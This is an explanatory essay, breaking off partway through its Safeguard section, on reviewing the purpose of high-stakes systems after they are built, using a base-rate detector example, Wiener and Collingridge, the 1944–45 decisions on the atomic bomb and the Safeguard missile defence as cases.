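# Reviewing the purpose of high-stakes systems after they are built

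## What it means to review the purpose of a finished system

In a purpose review, people decide whether the purpose an existing system was built for still holds, and whether the system should continue, change or stop. Such a review matters most for systems that can kill many people or do lasting damage, such as weapons, nuclear reactors, dams, airliners and some artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Operators and regulators often check the performance and safety of these systems, but people with the power to stop a system ask what it is for much less often.

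Purpose, in this sense, includes both the result the builders wanted and the assumptions about the world that made that result worth having. The builders of a flood barrier want to keep a town dry, and they assume that the river will keep flooding and that people will keep living behind the barrier. If the people move away, the barrier still works but no longer protects anyone. Engineers write such assumptions down. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), the international standard on the life cycle of systems, defines an "operational concept" as a statement of an organisation's "assumptions or intent" about how it will operate a system.

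### Checks that leave the purpose alone

Engineers verify a system by checking that it meets its specification, the written list of things it must do. NASA, the US space agency, describes this as proof that the product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements. Engineers validate a system by checking that it does what its users need in its real setting. In 1984, the software engineer Barry Boehm expressed the difference as two questions, repeated in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*: "am I building the product right?" for verification, and "am I building the right product?" for validation. A system can pass verification and fail validation, usually because the specification left out something users turned out to need.

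Validation is similar to a purpose review, but it differs in timing and in what the engineers take for granted. Under NASA's procedure, the team measures the product against "baselined" expectations, which the customer and others have approved and fixed, and resolves any problems before delivery. Engineers can repeat validation later. IEEE's *System Validation* notes that US Food and Drug Administration guidance covers periodic revalidation after software updates. Even then, engineers judge the system against the users' need. A team that revalidates a warning radar checks whether it still warns its operators in time, and has no reason to ask whether the country still needs the warning.

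In recertification, an official confirms again that a system meets the rules, usually safety rules. A system can meet every rule even if nobody needs it any more. Joshua Kroll of the Naval Postgraduate School found a similar gap in draft frameworks for responsible AI. In The Regulatory Review's *Responsible AI is a Management Problem, Not a Purchase* (2022), he argued that officials who work requirement by requirement keep adding controls and never investigate "whether slightly altered goals or methods could avoid risks altogether". His example is software that ranks women's job applications low because the employer has seldom promoted women. Engineers can adjust the ranking until it passes a bias test, but the employer will still not know why so few women are promoted.

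### A detector that still meets its specification

Suppose an agency runs a detector over 10,000 cases, such as parcels, travellers or bank transfers. According to its specification, the detector catches 80% of real threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases. The proportion of its alarms that are correct also depends on how many of the cases are threats.

| Share of cases that are threats | Threats caught | Harmless cases flagged | Alarms that are right |
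|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (1,000 threats) | 800 | 450 | 800 of 1,250, or 64% |
| 1% (100 threats) | 80 | 495 | 80 of 575, or about 14% |

In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of cases that are threats, the proportion of alarms that are correct is *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). As *p* shrinks, false alarms make up more of the total. To get back to 64% when only 1% of cases are threats, the engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.45%. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, likewise concluded that the false alarm rate limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins to computer networks.

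The machine has not changed, so a team that verified it again would measure 80% and 5% again and pass it. The validation report from the year of delivery, when one case in ten was a threat, is still accurate about that year. But the agency now catches a tenth as many threats as before and inconveniences slightly more harmless people.

*The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) explains that developers judge a detector by the share of threats that set it off, while operators judge it by the share of alarms that turn out to be threats. In its invented example, an air cargo scanner catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless items. Because only about 1% of items are dangerous, just 15% of the scanner's alarms are right. Operators lose faith in such machines and sometimes silence them. Cazares cites a US warship off Bahrain in 1987, where somebody had switched off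 an audible alarm because the beeping bothered him. The radar operator was looking away when the system flashed its visual warning of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

The agency may still be right to keep its detector. Six false alarms for each real threat may be acceptable if the threat is a bomb in an aircraft's hold, but far too many if each alarm puts an innocent person under investigation. The agency could also use the detector differently. In the cargo example, only 10 of the 9,510 items that raise no alarm contain a threat, so Cazares proposes using the scanner as a cheap first screen. A better and more expensive device then examines the 590 flagged items, and 81% of its alarms are right. Testing the detector cannot settle which course to take. Someone has to find out how common threats now are, which such tests do not measure, and then judge whether the detector is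 still worth using.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), raised the matter of purpose early in the history of automation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the popular belief that people can interfere at any moment with a machine they made. He granted that people can criticise a machine's workings in theory. In practice, a fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it did so, in which case the criticism comes too late to matter.

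Wiener also did not think an off switch was enough. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its own position. People may have the power to stop a machine but lack the information that would tell them to use it. He wrote that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener therefore advised anyone who starts a machine that they cannot effectively interrupt to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

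Taken alone, that advice applies only before a system starts. The owner of the bottle factory may well have wanted maximum output on the first day, but he lacked an occasion, some months later, to ask whether he still wanted it. An override point is a moment in a system's operation when a person can stop or redirect it, such as the wait for a second order in a nuclear bomber. It addresses only part of this problem, because it lets someone halt one operation but leaves the system behind it in place.

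Wiener saw the same problem in processes that run much more slowly than a human life. He wrote that fifty years in the development of science are like a day in the life of a person. A scientist's belief that science serves human ends therefore needs "continual scanning and re-evaluation", which no individual can fully carry out. Dams and weapons programmes are also slow processes of this kind, since they can outlast the careers of the people who approved them.

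### Why finished systems escape review

Money is part of the reason. Before construction, an opponent can cite the whole price. Afterwards, that money is spent whatever anyone decides, so only the running costs need to be weighed against the benefits. This can justify keeping a system whose purpose has weakened, but the money already spent is not itself a reason to spend more. Psychologists have studied people who make this mistake in experiments on escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for having started it.

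A finished system also has staff, suppliers and a budget. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups form around a technology and come to have an interest in keeping it going. These groups did not exist when the system was a proposal, and they are usually better organised than the people who would gain from its closure.

As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in 1980 that a young technology is easy to control, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. And "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". He thought this problem, known as Collingridge's dilemma, was worst for technologies with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure.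 His cases included nuclear power, big irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also blamed experts, because those who have committed themselves to a technology can avoid criticism where scrutiny is light or not independent. So he wanted societies to prefer decisions they could reverse cheaply, and to keep monitoring technologies after they became entrenched.

Since 1980, technological risks have proved easier to control than the dilemma would suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that rich democracies have brought many of these risks under control, though belatedly. Governments began to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads. Estimated annual deaths from respiratory illness caused by US coal-fired power stations fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading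 of Collingridge. But in both cases regulators made a technology cleaner and left it in service. Fitting a filter to a power station demands much less of its owners than asking whether the station should run at all, so success with filters is only weak evidence that the larger demand would succeed.

### Five questions to ask of any review

Purpose reviews go by many names, and a review with a grand title may have very little power. The answers to five questions show what a given review can do.

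- What sets it off? The trigger may be a date, an event, a cost overrun, a change to the system or a petition from outside.
- Who decides? The reviewer may be the operator, a regulator, a court, a legislature or a head of government. Operators know their system best and have the most to lose from closing it.
- What may the reviewer ask? The scope can be as narrow as "is it safe?" or as wide as "should it exist?"
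- What happens if nobody decides? By default, either the system carries on or its permission lapses.
- What can the reviewer impose? The remedy may be new conditions, a new use, suspension, closure or dismantling.

For the detector, the default could matter more than anything else on the list. If the agency's permission to run it lasts until somebody withdraws it, people with the power to act may never consider the fall in threats from 10% to 1%. If the permission instead expires every two years, the agency has to justify the detector again, and a reviewer can insist on current figures.

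### The 2008 framework for counterterrorism programmes

An early procedure for reviewing purpose as well as performance came out of the US response to terrorism. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by an expert committee of the National Research Council, contains a framework for judging government programmes that rely on information about individuals, from airport identity checks to the mining of commercial records. Its two broad questions are whether a programme works and whether it complies with the law and society's values.

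The test for effectiveness starts with the purpose. An agency should state its objective clearly, then answer whether the objective is worthwhile and lawful, whether there is a need for it, and whether some cheaper or less intrusive means would achieve it or already does. The agency may change the purpose later, but must do so explicitly. For legislators, the committee added the questions of whether the purpose will survive countermeasures and changes in technology, and whether procedures exist for re-evaluating it. In the committee's view, an acceptable rate of false positives depends on the purpose of the search and on how badly a false alarm affects the person flagged. The National Research Council concluded that data mining had helped businesses spot consumer fraud but was less useful against terrorism, because so little was known about which patterns identify terrorists.

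Officials should ask the questions about existing programmes as well as new ones, at regular intervals and whenever anyone changes a programme or finds a different use for it. Several people and institutions share the reviewer's role. A senior official, preferably one confirmed by the Senate, certifies in writing that the programme complies. An independent auditor checks it at least once a year, and Congress receives an annual report. For the most sensitive data, an outside body, typically a court, must also give authorisation.

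The framework was only advice, and the committee wrote that the government had received much of the same advice before and "largely failed to implement" it. In an appendix on the life cycle of programmes, the National Research Council recommends that agencies set performance thresholds before they deploy a system. If results in the field fall short, perhaps because the world has changed, the agency should immediately review whether to revoke the system's authorisation. The weakness of this design is that the agency itself has to act, and the authorisation stays in force by default until it does. An agency that put off the review could therefore keep running the programme.

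## The atomic bomb after Germany's defeat, 1944–1945

Nobody set a date or a threshold for reviewing the Manhattan Project, the secret US programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had concluded that Germany was not close to having one, and in May 1945 Germany surrendered. The project's factories were already running, and work on the bombs sped up. During those months, several people and groups tried to reopen the question of the bomb's purpose, or had a chance to.

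### How the German threat faded

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the start. In the summer of 1942 Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare, and they continued only modest research on reactors.

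Allied officials learned gradually that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German work was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely, but could not rule one out while some reports remained unexplained. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. When he briefed some of them again in June, he spoke of the race in the past tense. In late November, Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. Groves was not fully convinced until Allied troops had seized the German scientists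 and their materials in the spring of 1945.

His caution made some sense, because investigators who find no bomb project may have missed it, and a mistake could have led to London's destruction. But only Germany's complete defeat could meet his standard of proof.

Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, argues that by late 1944 the project had a momentum of its own. It had priority for scarce materials, and its managers needed results to justify using them. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that Congress would never investigate the project if it succeeded, and would investigate nothing else if it failed. James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, warned President Roosevelt in March 1945 of "relentless investigation and criticism" if the project failed. Congress could have asked earlier what the money was for, and Senator Harry Truman tried to in 1944, but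 the War Department refused him permission. The officials' worries look like escalation of commitment, though most of the officials also wanted to end the war.

### Rotblat's departure

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, worked with the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. In a 1985 article that Miller (2005) quotes in *leaving manhatten project*, Rotblat explained that he had wanted a bomb only to deter Germany from using one. He had never meant anyone to drop it, even on the Germans.

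Rotblat's doubts grew in March 1944 when, according to *Rotblat Account*, Groves remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then allies of the United States. By the end of the year Rotblat was sure that the Germans had abandoned their project, and with that "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

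Before Rotblat left, the laboratory's intelligence chief produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that agents had invented the conversations in it. The chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Makhijani (2025) notes that Rotblat was the only scientist who quit when the German threat disappeared. Because of the cover story, his colleagues never heard his argument for leaving, and nobody quit when Germany surrendered.

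Rotblat discussed the matter with colleagues before the ban and again long afterwards. The most common reason they gave for staying was curiosity. They wanted to know whether the calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and meant to take a stand once peace came. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide.

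These are one man's recollections after forty years, but at least one colleague remembered something similar. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, said late in life that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. The scientists who meant to speak after the test or after the war postponed reconsidering the purpose until their answer could no longer affect whether the bomb existed or, for those waiting until the war ended, whether anyone used it.

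### What officials said the bomb was for

Groves and his superiors discussed whether Germany's defeat would change anything. On 27 March 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, asked Groves whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard of nobody, and that backing out would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. According to his record, which Byers quotes, the two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". This was the closest the government came to reviewing the bomb's purpose, and the answer came from Groves, who headed the project.

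Four weeks later, Groves put a purpose for the bomb in writing. Under the heading "Purpose of development", *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) described a weapon that should help win the present war sooner and save American lives and money. The statement does not mention Germany. Truman, who had become president when Roosevelt died on 12 April, received the memo on 25 April at a meeting with Stimson and Groves. The historian Alex Wellerstein notes in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that the memo ran to 23 pages, the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and nearly all of it would have been new to Truman.

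### The Interim Committee

In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, set up the Interim Committee, a mostly civilian group. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Interim Committee* (2014), the committee's official task covered wartime controls, later publicity, and post-war research and legislation. It did not include deciding whether to finish or use the bomb, though the members soon discussed using it. Stimson chaired the committee, Byrnes represented Truman, and the other members included Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two leading civilian advisers on the project.

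On 31 May the committee's members and their scientific advisers discussed over lunch whether to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese before using it on them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* lists their reasons for rejecting the idea: the bomb might fail, the Japanese might shoot down the aircraft or move American prisoners into the area, and a later attack would lose its shock value. The next day the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, against a war plant surrounded by workers' homes. Stimson reported to Truman on 6 June.

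The objections to a demonstration were serious, but they concerned only how to use the bomb. Compton recalled that using it had seemed "a foregone conclusion" from the beginning. Groves later explained that the committee existed less to give advice than to show Americans and foreign leaders that the War Department had not decided alone.

Unlike the committee, the British government had the formal power to block the bomb's use. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. On 4 July 1945, Field Marshal Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee (1945), the joint body for atomic matters, that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan.

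### The Franck Report and the panel's reply

Scientists in Chicago had largely solved their technical problems by then and had more time to think than those at Los Alamos. The army ordered them to meet only in twos and threes, but the younger ones organised seminars anyway. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who first thought of an atomic bomb, wrote a memo for Roosevelt in March 1945 about the danger the weapon would later pose to American cities. Albert Einstein wrote to Roosevelt to get Szilard a hearing, but Roosevelt died with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then took the memo to Byrnes. As Szilard remembered it, Byrnes thought the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable".

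On 2 June Compton told the Chicago staff about the Interim Committee. A group of seven under the physicist James Franck, including Szilard, responded with a secret 16-page report dated 11 June. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, wrote that the "compelling reason" for building the bomb so fast had been fear of a German one. They now wanted the government to give priority to an international agreement to prevent nuclear war. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement needed, and proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. If Japan then ignored an ultimatum, the United States might use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and the American public.

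The group also answered the argument that taxpayers would demand a return on their money. It argued that the public accepted that the country had large stocks of poison gas it did not use, and so would understand that some weapons are only for extreme emergencies. The factories could switch to producing power and radioactive materials.

Franck and colleagues came closer than any other group to a full purpose review. They named the old reason for building the bomb, proposed a new one and found another use for the plant. They still did not ask the government to stop making bombs. They argued that if an agreement proved impossible, the United States should keep the weapon hidden for as long as it could, partly to build up a "really substantial stockpile" first.

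Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June. His covering memo complained that it left out two considerations, and assured Stimson that a panel of scientists would soon comment on it. Byers believes Compton meant to weaken the report's effect, and thinks his complaint was mistaken. The text supports her on at least one point, since Franck and colleagues do weigh the American lives that an early attack might save. A military censor later went over the report in ink, blotting out a sentence just after the passage on the fear of Germany. An original survives among the papers of Stimson's aides George Harrison and Harvey Bundy. There is no good evidence that the report reached Truman.

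The panel consisted of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. It replied on 16 June. In *Science Panel’s Report to the Interim Committee*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) acknowledged that their fellow scientists disagreed with one another. They could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and wrote, "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also denied having any "special competence" in the political, social and military problems that the bomb raised. Stimson's committee had asked them only about the "initial use" of the weapon, so they had no reason to consider whether its purpose still held.

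### The poll and the petition

In July, at Compton's suggestion, the chemist Farrington Daniels polled the Chicago scientists. Section chiefs showed their groups five possible courses of action, and each voter put a number in an envelope. According to Ptak (2008), about 250 people received the questions. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, counted 150 votes.

| Course | Votes | Share |
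|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the most effective military way | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb in public but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

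Daniels dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. The vote probably took place on Thursday the 12th, since Ptak places it before the first test explosion on 16 July.

People can read these figures in opposite ways. Of the 150 voters, 127 rejected immediate use in the most effective military way. But 131 chose a course that allowed eventual full use, and the most popular course, a "military demonstration in Japan", was vague enough to mean bombing a naval base or a town. None of the five courses would have halted the weapon's development. Daniels reported the count to Compton, who had signed the panel's advice in June. The public did not see the count until 1948.

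*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), signed by Szilard and 69 others, is dated 17 July, the day after the test. Until recently, the signers wrote, they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, against which the only defence might be to strike back in kind. With Germany's defeat, "this danger is averted". They asked Truman to rule out using the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities himself. Like the Franck group, they asked for limits on use but did not challenge the programme itself. Szilard mainly wanted a large number of scientists to put their moral opposition on record.

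The petition also reached Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched uranium. The microbiologist Howard Gest signed it there, as he recounts in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Groves had been looking for ways to act against Szilard since before the petition was final. On 4 July he wrote to Churchill's science adviser, Lord Cherwell, to ask about Cherwell's meeting with Szilard. The archivist Gene Dannen reproduces the letter in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*. After the war, someone drew up two lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. Dannen infers that officials used these lists to punish the signers. The petition ended up in the same War Department folder as the Franck Report. Truman was at the Potsdam conference in Germany and seems never to have seen the petition.

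### Whether the purpose had really lapsed

The scientists' case depends on the bomb having been meant to counter a German one, but there is evidence that officials saw its purpose differently from early on. On 5 May 1943 Groves, Bush, Conant and two other officers met as the Military Policy Committee, which supervised the project. According to Groves's summary, the general view was that the best target for the first bomb would be a Japanese fleet in the harbour of Truk, in the Pacific. General Styer suggested Tokyo, but others wanted deep water, so that a bomb that failed to explode would be hard to salvage. The committee chose the Japanese because they would be less likely than the Germans to learn from a dud.

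In 1995, Makhijani called this discussion a "blue-sky exercise" but found other signs that Germany was not the target. Later in 1943 the project chose the B-29 to carry the bomb, which the air force never intended to use in Europe. He found no plans for an atomic attack on Germany, and Groves wrote in April 1945 that the target "was always expected to be Japan". But the physicist Hans Bethe and the chemist Glenn Seaborg, both senior figures in the project, told Makhijani that they had assumed the target was Germany. Makhijani (2025) takes a firmer view in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, holding that officials "de-targeted" Germany at the 1943 meeting.

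That puts too much weight on the last item of a long meeting, held more than two years before any bomb was ready. The officers' reason for preferring Truk also depended on the German threat, because the Germans could learn something useful from a dud only if they were working on a bomb too. Seven weeks later Bush told Roosevelt that the emphasis of the programme would shift if the intended target were Japan rather than Germany. Even the choice of the B-29 has another explanation, since the head of the air force insisted on an American aircraft.

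Groves also said later that Roosevelt was willing to bomb Germany. According to Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop*, Roosevelt raised the idea on 30 December 1944, during the German offensive in the Ardennes. Neither Groves's nor Stimson's notes from the time mention it, so his recollection is weak evidence. Byers cites historians who conclude that officials never systematically considered using the bomb in Europe. That could be because they had a settled preference for Japan as the target, or because they were busy and expected Germany to fall before they had a bomb.

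People in the project therefore held different purposes at the same time. Rotblat wanted a deterrent, and his reason disappeared in late 1944. Bethe expected an attack on Germany, which remained possible until the surrender in May 1945. Stimson and Groves wanted a weapon that would shorten the war, and that purpose lasted as long as Japan fought on. Stimson (1947) maintained in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* that the whole aim had been to produce a military weapon, and that nothing else could have justified the cost in wartime. Groves (1963) told an interviewer that the project's leaders had never doubted that they would use the bomb. An honest review by these officials could well have ended in a decision to continue. The scientists had a different grievance, that Groves had used their fear of Germany to drive the work while keeping them out of any discussion of targets.

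In his 2025 book, Wellerstein argues that Truman took no part in the decision to use the atomic bomb, contrary to the familiar account in which he chose it over an invasion of Japan. Truman and Stimson did decide to take Kyoto, the old capital, off the list of targets. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein, unlike most scholars, thinks that Truman sincerely believed this and had misunderstood the plan. Historians still disagree about Truman's motives, including how far he wanted to impress the Soviet Union. But an essay on the history site Not Even Past takes a similar view of his role, concluding that we can say for certain only that he did not step in to stop a process already under way. If so, the bombs were going to be dropped unless somebody intervened.

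### The order of 10 August 1945

The army's written order to General Carl Spaatz on 25 July made that default explicit. Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, describes it as the closest thing to a presidential directive on using the bomb. The order required the air force to deliver further bombs "as soon as made ready by the project staff". Aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August under this order, and the second attack needed no new decision from Truman.

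On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves (1945), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, told the army's chief of staff, General George Marshall, that another bomb was ahead of schedule and could be ready to drop after 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memo that nobody was to release it over Japan without "express authority from the President". Wellerstein notes that nobody knows exactly when Marshall wrote this. On the afternoon of 10 August, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. According to the diary of Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, which Wellerstein trusts, Truman said that the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible, and that he did not like killing "all those kids". Groves later tried to take credit for the halt, but documents from the time show him working to get the next bomb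 ready as quickly as possible.

The new order created an override point after two bombs had fallen, and later presidents kept the authority it gave Truman. Dropping a bomb now required his approval, but factories kept producing material for more by default. The order also left Truman free to attack again. A British embassy telegram of 14 August, posted on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, shows him considering a third atomic attack only hours before he received Japan's surrender.

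## The Safeguard missile defence, closed as it was completed

Unlike the Manhattan Project, Safeguard was meant to be reviewed regularly. When President Richard Nixon announced this system for shooting down nuclear missiles in March 1969, he promised to re-examine it every year. Officials completed at least three annual reviews and recommended building more each time. In February 1976, less than five months after the Army finished the system, Congress shut it down by refusing to fund anything but its closure.

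### From cities to missile silos

Safeguard stood on the plains of North Dakota. Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, describes how its parts worked together. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar would detect missiles at long range and pass their paths to the Missile Site Radar, which was housed in a concrete pyramid. The second radar would track the missiles and guide two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. The long-range Spartan would attack above the atmosphere, and the extremely fast, short-range Sprint would attack any missiles that got through. By then, air resistance would have stripped away any light decoys, which could fool the defenders at higher altitudes.

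The Army had pressed for a missile defence since 1960. As Spinardi recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010), Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that decade, repeatedly refused. He expected an early system to go out of date quickly and feared an arms race. Defence also cost more than attack. A 1964 study found that to keep 70% of Americans alive in a nuclear war, the United States would have to spend at least $2 on limiting damage for every $1 the Soviet Union spent on adding to it. To keep 90% alive, it would have to spend $6.

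President Lyndon Johnson overruled McNamara in 1967, partly because he feared that Republicans would accuse him of leaving a gap in the country's defences. McNamara settled on a limited system called Sentinel (unrelated to the Sentinel missile of the 2020s). It would protect the population against the few simple missiles that officials expected China to build. Ten of its fifteen sites were in or near major cities, where residents did not want nuclear interceptors nearby. Critics called the sites "megaton magnets" because they would attract enemy fire. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, halted Sentinel in February 1969.

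Five weeks later Nixon brought back much the same equipment under a new name and moved it away from the cities. In the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969), he said that even a heavy defence of cities would leave 30 to 40 million people dead. A defence of Minuteman, the country's land-based nuclear missiles, could be far from perfect as long as enough missiles survived for the Soviets to fear retaliation. The first two sites would therefore protect Minuteman silos in North Dakota and Montana.

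Nixon's full plan kept the old purpose as well, because its twelve sites would also give the whole country a thin defence against a Chinese attack or an accidental launch. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, warned him that people with "at least two fundamentally different views" had united behind the plan. Some wanted to protect the silos and leave the cities undefended, while others hoped it would be a first step towards a large defence against the Soviet Union. The Senate split 50–50 in August 1969, and Safeguard survived on the casting vote of Vice President Spiro Agnew.

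### What the yearly reviews decided

Nixon told reporters that the annual review would cover the threat, any arms talks, and progress in the technology. The government would build the sites in phases so that each review could change the plan. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1971* (1973), Nixon wanted to do as much as necessary but "no more than required by the threat". In principle, a review could have led to a smaller system.

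The Department of Defense's *FY 73 Safeguard Rationale* (1972) contains the third review and an account of the first two.

| Review | What the administration proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 1970 | Continue the first two sites, start a third in Missouri and prepare five more | Congress approved the third site but allowed preparation at only one other, in Wyoming |
| February 1971 | Continue the first two, start building in Missouri and add a fourth site in Wyoming or Washington, DC | Congress withdrew permission to build in Missouri and allowed only preparation there and in Wyoming |
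| February 1972 | Build all four Minuteman sites, prepare one in Washington and keep the option of twelve | A treaty with the Soviet Union ended work outside North Dakota |

During the first review, Kissinger (1970), in *FY 71 Safeguard ABM Deployment Decision*, told Nixon that in one Army analysis the first two sites saved only 20 Minuteman missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. He nevertheless wrote that "we can hardly stop" those two sites, and he supported adding more. The low estimate thus became an argument for enlarging the system, because he held that the first two sites were never meant to work alone. He also argued that the Soviets would negotiate more seriously if construction continued.

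He also told Nixon that the government now needed a consistent account of what Safeguard was for. Until then, officials could give whichever purpose was "most congenial to the speaker and his audience". In August 1970 Senator John Sherman Cooper tried to cut $322.2 million for additional sites from the defence bill. The Senate rejected his amendment by 52 votes to 47, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 483* (1970).

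Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, had raised a more basic objection in April. Its managers told the White House that Safeguard would meet its technical specifications but contribute very little to its military missions. In other words, they expected it to pass verification and fail validation. Part of the trouble was the radar inherited from Sentinel. Each site had one Missile Site Radar, which was enough against a handful of Chinese missiles, but losing it in a Soviet attack would disable the whole site. The Army had asked for two per site, without success. According to Burr's *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (2000), Nixon wrote on Kissinger's memo about these doubts that the contractor's "real reasons" were probably its scientists and a fear of bad publicity.

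By the second review, Kissinger himself said that the government was "justifying a missile defense which won't work". Yet all four options he gave Nixon, in a memo filed with the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 97* (1971), continued construction at the first two sites. The most cautious option came from Gerard Smith, the chief arms negotiator, who wanted to minimise that construction. Smith had also proposed that the United States stop Safeguard for as long as the Soviets stopped deploying offensive missiles. Kissinger left that proposal off the list because he thought it needed more analysis.

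In the third review, officials gave three reasons to proceed: the technology was working, the Soviet threat had grown, and the United States and the Soviet Union had not yet reached an arms agreement. The system had succeeded in 19 of 23 tests, but those tests involved only one or two interceptors at a time, and few experts thought they resembled a large nuclear attack. Officials also estimated that a severe Soviet attack could reduce an undefended Minuteman force to 300 missiles or fewer as early as 1975. Burr points out that they did not estimate how much Safeguard would improve that figure.

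The threat test was especially one-sided. Officials treated growth in Soviet forces as a reason to build, although the same growth made Safeguard less likely to work. When Soviet deployment slowed in 1971, they again recommended going ahead, reasoning that better warheads could still endanger Minuteman. Nixon's three headings did not require anyone to ask whether the planned system would save enough missiles to be worth its cost.

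### One hundred interceptors

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It allowed each country one site to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field, with up to 100 interceptor launchers at each site. The United States was building at two missile fields, so it had to give one up. According to *Safeguard History*, a chronology of the programme, Laird suspended work in Montana the day after the signing. Contractors later buried most of the concrete there and left an unfinished radar building standing. Congress would not pay for a site in Washington. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per country, and the Soviets kept theirs around Moscow.

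That left North Dakota with 30 Spartans and 70 Sprints. Meanwhile, the Soviets were developing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The table gives the number of attacking missiles needed to use up all 100 interceptors if every interceptor destroys one warhead.

| Interceptors fired at each warhead | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
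|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 missiles | 34 missiles |
| 2, to allow for misses | 50 missiles | 17 missiles |

In general, if the defenders have *I* interceptors and fire *s* at each warhead, an attacker with *m* warheads on each missile needs *I* / (*s* × *m*) missiles, rounded up, to exhaust the interceptors. The defenders cannot intercept any warhead aimed at the silos after that.

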